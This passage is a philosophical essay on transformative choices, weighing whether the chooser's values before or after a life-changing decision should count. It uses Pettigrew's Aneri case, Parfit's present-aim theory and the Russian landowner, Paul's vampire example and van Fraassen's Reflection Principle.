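# Whose preferences count when an experience changes what a person values

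## Choices that change what the chooser values

Theories of rational choice usually start from what the chooser wants, but some choices change that. People who have a child, emigrate, take up a religion or enter a demanding profession often come to care about different things, so that a life they would once have refused comes to suit them. Philosophers disagree about whose preferences should settle such a choice. They often speak of "selves", where a self is a person during a period in which their values stay the same. Using the term does not require believing that one human being is literally several. The choice could be settled by the preferences of the self before the change, those of the self after it, those of each possible self about its own life only, or a weighted average of them all.

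The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, begins with Aneri, who has two job offers, one as a conservation officer for her local council and one as a trainee police officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job mostly means following protocols from committees she won't sit on, but it leaves her some room for self-direction, while police work leaves very little. With her present values, conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But Aneri knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, and she expects police training to make her value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones.

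In an attitude grid for this case, each row is a self, each column is a life, and each number measures how strongly that self values that life. The numbers here are illustrative, not Pettigrew's, and are chosen on the assumption that all three selves share one scale.

| | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 6 | 2 |
| Aneri if she takes conservation | 6 | 2 |
| Aneri if she joins the police | 4 | 7 |

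Aneri now prefers a job in conservation to one in the police, by 6 to 2. If she joined the police, she would come to prefer the police job, by 7 to 4. She need not be mistaken about what the jobs are like, either now or after the change.

### Why the standard theory needs one set of values

The orthodox account of rational choice is expected utility theory. A utility is a number for how strongly a person values an outcome, and a credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1. To evaluate an option, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that it will come about if she takes the option, and adds up the results:

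EU(a) = Σ P(s, supposing a) × U(a and s)

Here a is the option, s ranges over the possible states of the world, P is her credence and U is her utility. She should take an option with the highest total.

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk might value rain with the umbrella at 4, a dry walk carrying it at 6, rain without it at 0, and a dry walk with her hands free at 10. If her credence in rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4 and leaving it has an expected value of 7, so she should leave it. If her credence is 0.7, the expected values are 4.6 and 3, so she should take it.

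The formula contains only one function U. This is harmless in the umbrella case, because the walker will care about staying dry as much in the street as she did at the door. Aneri cannot be sure that her values will stay the same, so she has to decide whether to put in 6 and 2 or 4 and 7. Better evidence about the change will not answer this. If she were 90% confident that police training would alter her values as the grid shows, she would know how likely the police self is to come about if she enrols, but no degree of confidence would settle how much that self's preferences ought to count.

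Some philosophers reply that the standard theory already has an answer. In *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) reports their objection that agents in that theory decide on their current preferences alone, so a life-changing decision is simply a very uncertain one. On this view, Aneri takes the conservation job. This fairly describes what the formula yields when she enters her present utilities, but it doesn't explain why she should enter those.

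A subtler version of the reply holds that Aneri's present utilities already include whatever weight she wants to give her later values. Pettigrew grants that this would work if utilities only summarized a person's preferences between options, but he thinks they are real states of mind that a person consults when deliberating. He therefore distinguishes "local" utilities, which measure what a person values at a given time, from the "decision-making" utilities the person should use to choose, and asks how the second should depend on the first.

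The common scale is also an assumption. Like temperature scales, utility scales have a conventional zero and unit. Doubling every number in a person's utility function and adding 1 describes the same values equally well, just as 68°F and 50°F describe the same temperatures as 20°C and 10°C. Rescaling one self's utilities this way preserves the rankings within a row of the grid, but it can reverse the comparison between the police self's 7 and the conservation self's 6 unless something ties the two scales together.

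### New information, new experience, new values

A preference can change while the values behind it stay the same. Suppose Aneri joins the police, finds that officers have far more discretion than she had thought, and likes the job for that reason. Her credences about the job have changed, but she wanted some room for self-direction before and still does. If a friend in the force had told her about the discretion beforehand, her preference would have changed then. In Pettigrew's case, she predicts correctly what the job is like, but how much she minds the conformity changes.

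Some apparent changes of value also turn out not to be real changes, even when nobody learns anything. Pettigrew imagines preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asked him on Monday which to deliver on Friday, he would choose the chocolate, because he wants the pleasure of eating all week and only the flavour that gives it varies. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a diner who wants dessert while ordering a huge meal but won't want it by the time it comes. He may want the dessert only on the condition that he still wants it then. If so, he does not now prefer a future in which he gets an unwanted dessert, and his earlier and later preferences don't conflict. A genuine conflict requires an earlier desire without that condition.

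The ice cream case can be explained by a preference that never changes, and the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried in 1977 to explain even addiction and the power of advertising with stable tastes. For Aneri, though, it is hard to name something she wants throughout. Pettigrew's best candidate is "getting whatever she endorses at the time". Her deepest value then stays the same, and each moment of a career is scored by how well it suits her values at that moment. But this method already assumes an answer to whose preferences count. It favours the police career, by 7 to 6, and would do so however far the job took her from what she cares about now. Pettigrew objects that it ignores her current values altogether. The conflict in the grid is therefore better treated as real.

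The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) brought these choices to wide attention, distinguishes epistemically transformative experiences from personally transformative ones. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have known without the experience. A personally transformative experience changes her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* lists tasting Vegemite and seeing colour for the first time as probably only epistemically transformative. Falling in love tends to be both, and so does becoming a parent, which is Paul's main example.

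The two kinds of transformation cause different problems. Paul holds that a person judges how much she would value an outcome by imagining what it would be like to live it, and she cannot do this for an experience unlike any she has had. An epistemic transformation therefore leaves cells of the grid blank. Critics have suggested several ways to fill them. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that none of them can describe. They argue that a person can rationally choose to look without knowing what the experience will be like. Paul replies that a choice based on other people's valuations is not authentically the chooser's own.

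A personal transformation adds rows to the grid, and the dispute about imagination matters much less here. Aneri's grid has no blank cells, and her present self and her police self would still disagree even if testimony or a perfect imagination had supplied every number in it.

### Three shapes of case

Cases also differ in how the later preferences depend on the choice. Aneri's choice is self-confirming because she will afterwards prefer whichever job she takes. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has been planning a novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards beyond what the book could meet. Her choice is self-frustrating because, whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had done the opposite. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes a similar case, in which someone will prefer being single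 if married and being married if single.

Some preferences change whatever the person chooses. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and if he opts in now, he cannot back out. He would like to opt in, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children, whether or not he has opted in.

| | Preferred now | Preferred later, if the person acts on the present preference | Preferred later, if the person does the opposite |
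|---|---|---|---|
| Aneri | conservation | conservation | police |
| Cheragh | writing the novel | not having written it | having written it |
| Fernando | giving to charity | keeping the money | keeping the money |

Pettigrew takes the terms "self-reinforcing" and "self-frustrating" from Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015). That paper has a broader subject, theories under which a person's beliefs about what she will do can affect what she ought to do.

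Which simple rules can help depends on the structure of the case. Asking "will I be glad I did it?" doesn't help Aneri or Cheragh choose, because Aneri would be glad of either option and Cheragh of neither. The question gives Fernando a definite answer, but one he now rejects. Unlike Fernando, Aneri can choose her future values by choosing her job, which exposes her to the charge of picking values that are easy to satisfy. Fernando controls only what his later self will have to live with.

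### Old Person and New Person

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described such choices nearly thirty years before Paul's book. In *Opting* (1985), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) illustrates medium and small decisions with a trip to the grocery store. Planning the week's food is a medium decision, suited to weighing pros and cons. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, where there is nothing to weigh and the shopper just picks. In a big decision, the chooser may lose the outlook she uses to weigh her options.

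Ullmann-Margalit calls making a big decision "opting" and says it has four features. The decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and values; it is impossible or extremely hard to reverse; the person knows both of these things while deciding; and the rejected life keeps a "shadow presence" afterwards, as a standard for judging the chosen one. She distinguishes opting from converting, in which the person feels that there is no alternative, and from drifting, in which the person takes a string of small steps without noticing where they lead. Aneri could resign from the police, but Ullmann-Margalit points out that going back on such a decision may not even make sense once the person who made it has changed.

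Ullmann-Margalit starts from the usual notion of rational choice, which is taking the option that best satisfies one's desires, given one's beliefs. These beliefs and desires form a person's "rationality base". Opting replaces that base with another, and the person cannot know in advance what the new one will be. They can reason only from the base that the decision will replace. She concludes that the usual notion of rational choice does not apply to opting. She does not conclude that people who opt are irrational, because acting irrationally requires that there be a rational way to act, and here there may be none. She leaves open whether people can opt reasonably, in some weaker sense than optimally.

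She recommends making the decision smaller where possible, for example, by living together before marrying or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a chair there. This is sensible advice if the trial doesn't change the person's values. But if each step changes them slightly, the person will judge the trial by somewhat different values from those they started with, and the procedure starts to look like drifting.

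The argument relies heavily on the new base being unknowable, but often it is knowable. Aneri, for example, has a fair idea of what the police would do to her. The difficulty remains even without that premise, as a story in a note to Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) illustrates. A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had foreseen, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls the pre-change self Old Person and the post-change self New Person. Old Person preferred not to have New Person's preferences, but New Person approves of having them. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he opted rightly by asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

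In this story, second-order preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) changed along with the rest. Pettigrew notes that they often do, so appealing to them only replaces the original disagreement with one about which preferences to have.

Ullmann-Margalit concludes more than her argument supports. She shows that a definition of rationality relative to one base can't be used to choose between two. This does not rule out an acceptable rule that takes both bases as inputs, though anyone who proposes one has to defend it without simply presupposing Old Person's outlook or New Person's.

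### Better life, rational choice, another person's duty

"Which should Aneri choose?" can mean which life is better for her, which choice is rational for her, or what somebody else should do on her behalf. An argument that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. Suppose that joining the police would in fact give her the better life. It might still be rational for her to take the conservation job, given what she believes and values when she decides. And if her brother found the council's offer on the doormat, he would hardly be entitled to throw it away, even though she would be better off in the police.

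Bricker defines the prudent act as the one that would in fact turn out best for the agent, whether or not the agent could know it, and he declines to say whether acting prudently is rational. He judges a life by the person's own concept of the good, which changes over time, so even deciding which life is better is difficult. In deciding what to do, the agent also partly decides who to become. An instruction to satisfy one's lifelong preferences as far as possible would be circular, because the act helps to create them. The agent has to compare acts by the preferences each would produce and how far the resulting life would satisfy them. Bykvist has presented his marriage case both as a question about what it is prudent to do and, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, as a question about how well off the person is. Pettigrew writes about rational choice, and his answer uses the chooser's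 present credences with a weighted average of utilities from past, present and future selves.

Other people's duties to someone whose values change raise separate considerations. In a case that Pettigrew adapts from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, a young Russian count, Pyotr, is a socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will pass the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can void the document, and she promises him that she will refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, no longer a socialist, he asks. Anna has to decide whether he is in a position to release her from her promise, and she could know which outcome would be better for him without knowing whether he is. Fernando's pension raises a similar conflict between an earlier and a later self, but nobody has promised him anything. Governments have no such promise to guide them either, and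 in a post for Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew treats the question of when they may intervene in people's lives as distinct from the individual's own problem.

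## The case for the preferences held before the change

The simplest answer to Aneri's question is that she should go by what she values when she decides. On this view, the utilities in the expected utility formula are her present ones, and she should take the conservation job, by 6 to 2. Her later preferences count only as facts about the outcomes, which she may or may not care about. The 2 she gives to police work already includes how much she now cares about being content in her job in ten years. If she cared far more about contentment and far less about how she came by it, that number might be 7, and she should then join the police. On this view, people should give their later selves whatever weight their present values assign, which may be a great deal or none.

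One argument for the view has two premises:

1. A rational action expresses the agent's own reasons.
2. The only values that are the agent's own, at the time of acting, are the ones she holds then.

It follows that Aneri acts rationally only if she acts on her present values.

The first premise explains what seems wrong with handing a big decision to somebody else. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine, who faced a choice about spinal surgery as a teenager, gives the example of someone who proposes marriage because their friends are satisfied with their own marriages. The reasons seem to be the friends' and not the person's own. Aneri might feel the same about a police officer's love of conformity, even if the officer is her later self. But the writer doubts that deferring to others is inauthentic if the person who defers takes their judgement or experience to be a genuine reason. Aneri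 can therefore treat the officer's contentment as her own reason if she thinks it matters. The first premise only rules out deference that she sees no reason for.

The second premise is easier to dispute. Aneri's sixties will be as much hers as her twenties, and one might argue that the values she holds then will be equally hers. Parfit gave the best-known reply to this objection.

### Parfit's present-aim theory

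Present-aim theory, as Parfit calls it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on her aims at the time of acting. *Parfit's P* (2024) points out that this is a family of theories, of which Parfit describes three.

According to the instrumental version, each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones together can outweigh the strongest. Desires for things only as means to an end don't count separately, and the ends themselves are not open to criticism.

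The deliberative version replaces Aneri's actual desires with those she would have, at the time of acting, if she knew the relevant facts, was thinking clearly and was free from distorting influences. This would correct her preference if she had misjudged how many committees the council has. But any desire she would still have under those conditions gives her a reason to act. Parfit borrows Hume's example of a man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. If this man is informed and clear-headed, the deliberative version implies that he could rationally set off a doomsday machine.

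Parfit therefore favours a critical version, in which some desires are irrational in themselves and provide no good reason for acting, while others may be rationally required. Desires can also be irrational in combination, for example if someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. With those exceptions, a person has most reason to do what best fulfils her present desires, and her ideals and moral beliefs can count too.

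None of these versions of the present-aim theory implies that people should live for the moment. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end permanently in a minute. Pressing a button would stop it at once, but it would return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If he should do whatever improves his present state of mind, he should press the button. Under the present-aim theory, what he should do depends on what he now wants, and almost anyone in his position would want to avoid the fifty years of agony.

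### Favouring oneself but not the present

Parfit argues mainly against the self-interest theory, according to which each person has most reason to do what would be best for herself over her whole life, counting all parts of her future equally. If a good life is one in which a person's desires are fulfilled, this theory gives the desires Aneri would have as an officer the same weight as her present ones.

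| | May the agent favour her own aims over other people's? | May she favour her present aims over her later ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory | yes | yes |
| Self-interest theory | yes | no |
| Impartial benevolence | no | no |

Parfit argues that the self-interest theory is unstable. If a moralist asks a self-interested person to give everyone's aims equal weight, she can reply that the question is what *she* should do, and that other people's aims are not hers. But a present-aim theorist can then tell her that the question is what she should do *now*, and that her later aims are not hers now. If she answers that it doesn't matter when someone has a desire, the moralist will ask why it matters who has it. Parfit concludes that if reasons can be relative to persons, they can also be relative to times.

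Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, agrees with Parfit that the self-interest theory is false, but thinks that people who find it plausible need no special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit himself gives rational importance to pain but presumably not to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for that distinction. Adams prefers Parfit's simpler objection to the theory, that some other desires, such as those for achievement or for the good of others, are no less rational than concern for oneself.

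Adams seems right that the analogy between "I" and "now" isn't enough to support the argument. Aneri may one day be the officer, but she will never be her neighbour. Parfit grants some force to a similar point, that every later time will at some time be "now" for her while other people will never be "me". Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't single out the present, because complete impartiality between persons and times would also avoid the instability. It mainly challenges views that give weight to different times in one person's life but not to other people, such as Pettigrew's average of a single person's past, present and future selves.

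### The nineteenth-century Russian

In Parfit's original version of the story of Pyotr and Anna, an unnamed young socialist knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants and asks his wife never to consent to revoking it. He tells her that these ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks for her consent as only "his corrupted later self". She promises. In middle age, after losing his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

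Parfit asks how the wife could still think herself bound by her promise. Normally, the person who received a promise can waive it, whatever its content. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as with a smoker begging for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, or Odysseus tied to the mast. But the landowner is clear-headed. Parfit answers that the wife may believe she made her promise to the young man, that he has in a sense ceased to exist, and that the landowner cannot release her on the young man's behalf. A promise to someone who has died can bind in the same way. Parfit says this is partly a truth about whom she loves and feels loyal to.

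The story gives the view some support. The young man acts rationally when he restricts his future choices, because he cares about who gets the land and doesn't want to leave the decision to a future self whose opinion he rejects. The story also suggests that a person's values can still have a claim on others after that person has given them up.

Parfit's example doesn't show that the landowner should honour his old ideals. On the present-aim theory, he now has most reason to try to get the land back. Parfit even doubts that the young man could have bound his older self by a promise. Someone can promise to help another person and all of that person's later selves, but if he says "I, and all of my later selves, shall help you", he may have committed only his present self. The wife's duty rests on her own promise, without which she would have much weaker grounds for refusing. Some readers may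 side with the young man because they approve of giving land to peasants. They could test this by imagining a young reactionary who legally prevents the liberal he may become from giving away his estate.

### When to defer to the later self

A diner who wants dessert only if he will still want it when it comes has what Parfit calls a desire conditional on its own persistence. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, provided one still wants to then. Such desires are common when people want something for the satisfaction it will bring, since getting it won't satisfy them once the desire has gone.

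Other desires do not depend on the person continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions and her fears about them. By the end of the journey, he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. To tell whether a desire depends on its own persistence, a person can ask, "Do I want this to happen even if I later stop wanting it?"

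Ideals normally pass this test, because they rest on a judgement that something is worth wanting. The young Russian thinks the peasants ought to have the land even if he stops thinking so in middle age. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he regards all of these as mere tastes, it may be prudent to keep a respectable life possible. But if he is convinced that his future values are worthless, the self-interest theory would still require him to give them equal weight, and so to hesitate before signing a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give the same weight to values one believes justified and values one believes contemptible.

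This distinction helps decide when the present self should defer. Suppose Aneri wants room for self-direction only because she would feel stifled without it. Police training would remove both the desire and the stifled feeling, so this desire gives her no objection to the officer's life. If she also wants to enjoy her work, then by her own present preferences she should defer to the officer she would become and join the police. Suppose instead she thinks that people ought to use their own judgement and that constant obedience makes them worse. Then the officer's contentment is part of what she objects to, and she should take the conservation job. Her preference for conservation might look the same in both cases, so someone might have to ask her why she has it to tell them apart.

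A person may also defer to her later values because she expects to become wiser. Parfit agrees that she should then trust those values more, but adds that if she can already say what the change will be and thinks it an improvement, she has in effect changed her mind. If she thinks it a corruption, she has no such reason to defer. Doubt about the values she happens to hold today gives her no reason to favour her own later opinions in particular, because the same doubt applies to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right as she is.

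Unconditional desires that are not ideals are more awkward for the view. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to want something else. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. The present-aim theory apparently implies that, at 20, he should have bound himself to a poet's career if he could. This is harder to accept than the Russian's document, because the young Parfit need not have thought that his older self would be making a mistake.

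### Choosing in order to find out

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, Paul describes a person who, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't know what she is choosing between. All her friends have become vampires. They love it and urge her to join them, but they say that no human can understand what it is like. She can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and her friends' enthusiasm now reflects the preferences of vampires. Paul concludes that the best way to make such choices is to ask whether we want to discover who we'll become.

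The chooser may not know how good a vampire's life would be for her, but she can know in advance whether she wants to find out. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul as saying that even choices that lead to hardship bring revelation, including about the preferences one ends up with.

But the desire to discover is a present preference, so someone who acts on it is still choosing by values she holds before the change and may not hold afterwards. A new parent might come to think curiosity a poor reason for having had a child. Paul's proposal is therefore best understood as a way of applying the present-preference view when the chooser can't fill in the grid, and it doesn't resolve the conflict between the selves. *Choosing to be changed* objects that choosing only for the sake of revelation would leave out the chooser's practical identity and her moral reasons.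 The young Russian might be curious about life as a conservative landowner, but his curiosity would hardly answer his objection to becoming one.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes a rival proposal based on "proleptic" reasons, which are reasons a person doesn't yet fully grasp. Someone who signs up for a music appreciation class must already care a little about classical music, but takes the class to learn what its value is. A person could choose parenthood in a similar way. She would then have a reason of her own, before the change, to move towards her later values, but only if she already has some inkling of them. Nagel's young man, who is sure his future values are worthless, has no such reason.

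### Choices that themselves change the chooser

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) claims that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit have concentrated on the less troubling kind of case. In their examples, an event that follows the choice, such as gaining sight or having a child, transforms the person. Chang calls these choices "event-based" and argues that standard theories of rational choice can handle them. In a "choice-based" case, making the choice is what transforms the person. Her examples include a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone. The decision may change who she is before she treats any patients there.

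Standard theories assume that choosing something can't give a person a reason to choose it. Otherwise, people could justify anything, even jumping off a cliff, just by deciding to do it. Chang rejects this assumption for "thick" choices, in which a person commits herself to an option. By committing, the person creates new reasons for herself and so changes who she is. Chang places constraints on this power to try to avoid the cliff problem.

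If Chang is right, an action can express the agent's own reasons even if she didn't have all of them beforehand. The surgeon need not find an answer in her existing preferences or ask what the volunteer will think. But this helps Aneri less. She could gain a reason to do police work by committing herself to it, but her love of conformity would come from the training, and she would still have to decide whether to commit herself to a job that will have this effect on her.

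### Regret, Tuesdays and a moving present

Parfit argues, against a common view, that it can be rational to do what you know you will regret. He imagines borrowing a large sum to help some people in great distress, knowing that he will have to repay it through years of work in a profession he detests. Later he gets to know another group in distress. He doesn't think they have a stronger claim, but he is now more vividly aware of them, and he regrets the loan because he can't borrow again. Taking the loan was still rational, given what he most wanted at the time. Regret shows that a choice was mistaken when it comes from learning something that mattered by the chooser's own standards at the time. It shows much less when those standards have changed. Cheragh will have regrets whether or not she writes her novel, so a rule against foreseeable regret would forbid both options, while her present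 preferences favor writing it. Those preferences are also the same whatever she does. They therefore avoid a difficulty that Bykvist raises for theories that use a person's actual preferences, which is that later preferences can depend on the choice.

The view looks worse when the present self doesn't care about the future one. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking and knows he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later, but hardly cares. Because Parfit allows people to care less about a future self they have few psychological connections with, he can't call all such imprudence irrational. He says it is morally wrong, just as imposing the same risk on somebody else would be.

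Parfit's best-known example of an irrational preference is more extreme. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. He has no false beliefs about pain, calendars or personal identity. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference and considers it irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

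The man's choice is rational under the instrumental version of the present-aim theory. It is also rational under the deliberative version if his indifference survives clear thinking about the facts. Only under the critical version can it be irrational. Anyone who finds the choice irrational should therefore give up the claim that a person's present preferences are beyond criticism.

A critic might also ask why a self's satisfaction should count for less because it comes later, any more than because it falls on a Tuesday. There is a good answer for ideals, since the young Russian discounts the landowner's wishes because he thinks them wrong, and he would think so whatever their date. The answer is less clear for ordinary well-being. Parfit notes that the critical version can require each person to care equally about all parts of her life, so long as this need not be her dominant concern. A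 person's well-being depends partly on whether she gets what she wants at the time, so if Aneri must care about the officer's well-being, she must give some weight to the officer's preferences. The requirement doesn't determine how much weight.

The last difficulty is that the view favours Aneri's pre-change values only because she is choosing before the change. Once she has been an officer for five years and is wondering whether to resign, the same view favours the values she has as an officer. It can also be rational for her to do something now that it will later be rational for her to undo. Nagel complained that such a theory would have a person "lay traps and insurmountable obstacles" for her future self.

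Following the present-aim theory can leave a person worse off by the standards of all her selves. Suppose an earlier and a later self can each do something that advances her own aims by 2 and sets back the other's by 3. Whatever the other does, each does better by her own aims if she acts. But if both act, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. Parfit accepts this, but replies that the theory is about what a person has reason to do at a particular time, and that each act still best serves the aims she has when she performs it. He also doesn't think the self-interest theory is refuted by the fact that a group of self-interested people can do worse by their own standards than a group of moral people.

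The reply defends the theory's consistency, but it also shows how little authority the theory gives to the pre-change self. Fernando can commit part of his pension to charity now, and he will be unable to take it back once he retires. The theory lets the younger Fernando do this because he acts first, and it includes no argument that his values are better.

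## The case for the preferences held after the change

Fernando's younger self decides what happens to the pension because he signs first, but the older Fernando has to live on what is left. One might therefore base such choices on the preferences a person has after the change. On this view, Fernando should keep the money for his children, and Aneri should join the police, because as an officer she would prefer that job by 7 to 4.

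Two separate reasons support this view. The first is that the later self lives with the result. Aneri may choose in an afternoon and then spend thirty years as a police officer. The second is that the later self knows more, certainly about what the job is like and perhaps about what is worth wanting. Either reason can apply without the other. A retired officer knows more than Aneri about police work but won't have to live her life, while someone who gradually becomes a heavy drinker has to live with the result and may be no wiser for it.

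### Living with the result

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argues from ordinary prudence. Suppose a woman will be in Italy next summer and will then have a reason to speak Italian. She seems to have a reason to start learning it now. But if all reasons came from present desires, she would have no reason to prepare unless she now wanted something that learning Italian would serve, even if she knew she would need the language. Nagel finds this absurd and concludes that reasons are timeless, so that a reason to do something next summer is already a reason to prepare for it. *Nagel's Internalism* draws out the implication that the trip gives her a reason to enrol in a beginners' course now and a reason to speak the language fluently once she is there.

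The argument rests on a claim about what it means to last through time. Nagel holds that the present is only one time among others, and that a person who ignores the reasons she will have later treats her future as less real than her present. A present-aim theorist can reply that nearly everyone who plans a holiday already cares how it will go. That reply doesn't cover the rare traveller who doesn't care, and Parfit thinks that theories that derive reasons from desires cannot explain why future reasons have authority now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer answers that Parfit is only partly right, but accepts that future reasons sometimes have this authority.

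Aneri's case differs from the Italian example, though, because the traveller has nothing against speaking Italian, whereas Aneri objects to becoming an officer, as Nagel's young man objects to the security and status he will one day value. If reasons are timeless, she has to count both her present reasons and those she would have as an officer, and Nagel's argument gives the later ones no priority. Spending thirty years as an officer might be a reason to give the later ones more weight, but her present reasons would still count.

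The traveller will also go to Italy whether or not she learns the language, but Aneri will have an officer's reasons only if she becomes an officer. It is unclear why Aneri should act now on reasons she can avoid ever having.

### When a change of values is learning

The second ground goes back to John Stuart Mill, who proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both. The post-change self seems to be such a judge, since she remembers the old life and is living the new one. But Mill wanted judges who could still appreciate both pleasures. If police training has dulled Aneri's taste for self-direction, she may no longer be fit to judge it, even if she remembers it well.

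Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people like the student in the music appreciation class, who defers to the listener she hopes to become. Aneri differs because she expects to value conformity more but isn't trying to.

Both ideas are most persuasive if there is something to get right. Pettigrew works out what would follow if there were a single correct scale of value. A person's utilities would then be her best estimates of how valuable things really are:

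U(a and s) = Σ P(V is correct) × V(a and s)

Here V ranges over the scales of value that might be correct, and P is her credence in each. On this view, a change in her values is a change of opinion about which scale is correct, so deciding which self to follow means deciding which opinions to use.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle as an answer for opinions in general. It requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident now. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up 60% or 70% confident, she should be 65% confident now.

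Pettigrew applies this to Effie, who is 20 and wondering whether to join the army. She is indifferent now, but she expects that by 30 she will either admire a soldier's life or disapprove of it. She thinks these are equally likely, whatever she does in the meantime. She believes that one of two scales of value is correct.

| | Soldier | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| First scale | 9 | 5 |
| Second scale | 1 | 5 |
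| Effie at 20, 50% confident in each scale | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, 90% confident in the first | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, 90% confident in the second | 1.8 | 5 |

She now values soldiering at 5, the average of the 8.2 and 1.8 she might later give it. Her present view already takes account of what she may come to think, so she gets the same answer whether she chooses by her present values or her expected later ones.

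The principle fails when the later opinions are no better than the present ones. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will be confident she is floating in outer space, but she shouldn't believe it now. One repair is to defer only to later opinions that will be rational and rationally reached. This would let Fernando ignore his later self if he thinks his generosity will simply wear off. But Pettigrew argues that even this is too strong. Suppose the evidence about a stock market crash allows any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. Someone at 0.45 may know that she will drift to 0.46 over the next two hours without learning anything, but she has no obligation to move to 0.46 now. Fernando's partner Franklin is in this position about values. He would now give to health charities, knows that by retirement he will favour educational ones, and thinks both preferences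 reasonable.

Later opinions are therefore evidence, and their weight depends on how reliable they are. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people assess a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, and nobody can predict which one. If you are one of the ten and judge a hypothesis true, you should be 90% confident in it. Suppose you then ask one of the others at random. If she disagrees, your confidence should fall to 50%, because the chance that you are right and have picked the one dissenter (0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1) equals the chance that you are the dissenter. If she agrees, you can be certain. Pettigrew adds that the other nine could be your own future selves.

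For Aneri, the cause of the change therefore matters. If police training makes recruits value conformity whether or not it is valuable, she would expect the officer she would become to approve regardless, so that approval gives her no evidence. It would be better evidence if officers came to value conformity by seeing what happens when colleagues ignore procedure. Even then, Aneri would decide using her present credences, revised in light of what she expects the officer to think, so her later self's view would count only as evidence.

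Pettigrew doesn't believe there is a single correct scale. He accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. But the theory also requires a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much, and he finds it very implausible that such a fact exists.

Without such facts, the argument for deference doesn't carry over from beliefs to values. Pettigrew's reason is that beliefs, unlike values, share a goal. Suppose one member of a group has to decide for everyone. If they all have the same values, she can listen to everyone's opinions, revise her own and act on the result. The others may think she judged badly, but she has not ignored anything they care about. If their values differ, listening to everyone and then acting on her own values would be unfair to the rest. A later self with different values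 is like those other members. The later self has a claim to be considered, but so does the present self, who could complain just as fairly if the later self decided alone.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often defer to their later selves without any theory. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of deciding whether to work on a paper or go out to a film. She realizes that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she works, and this seems a perfectly good way to decide.

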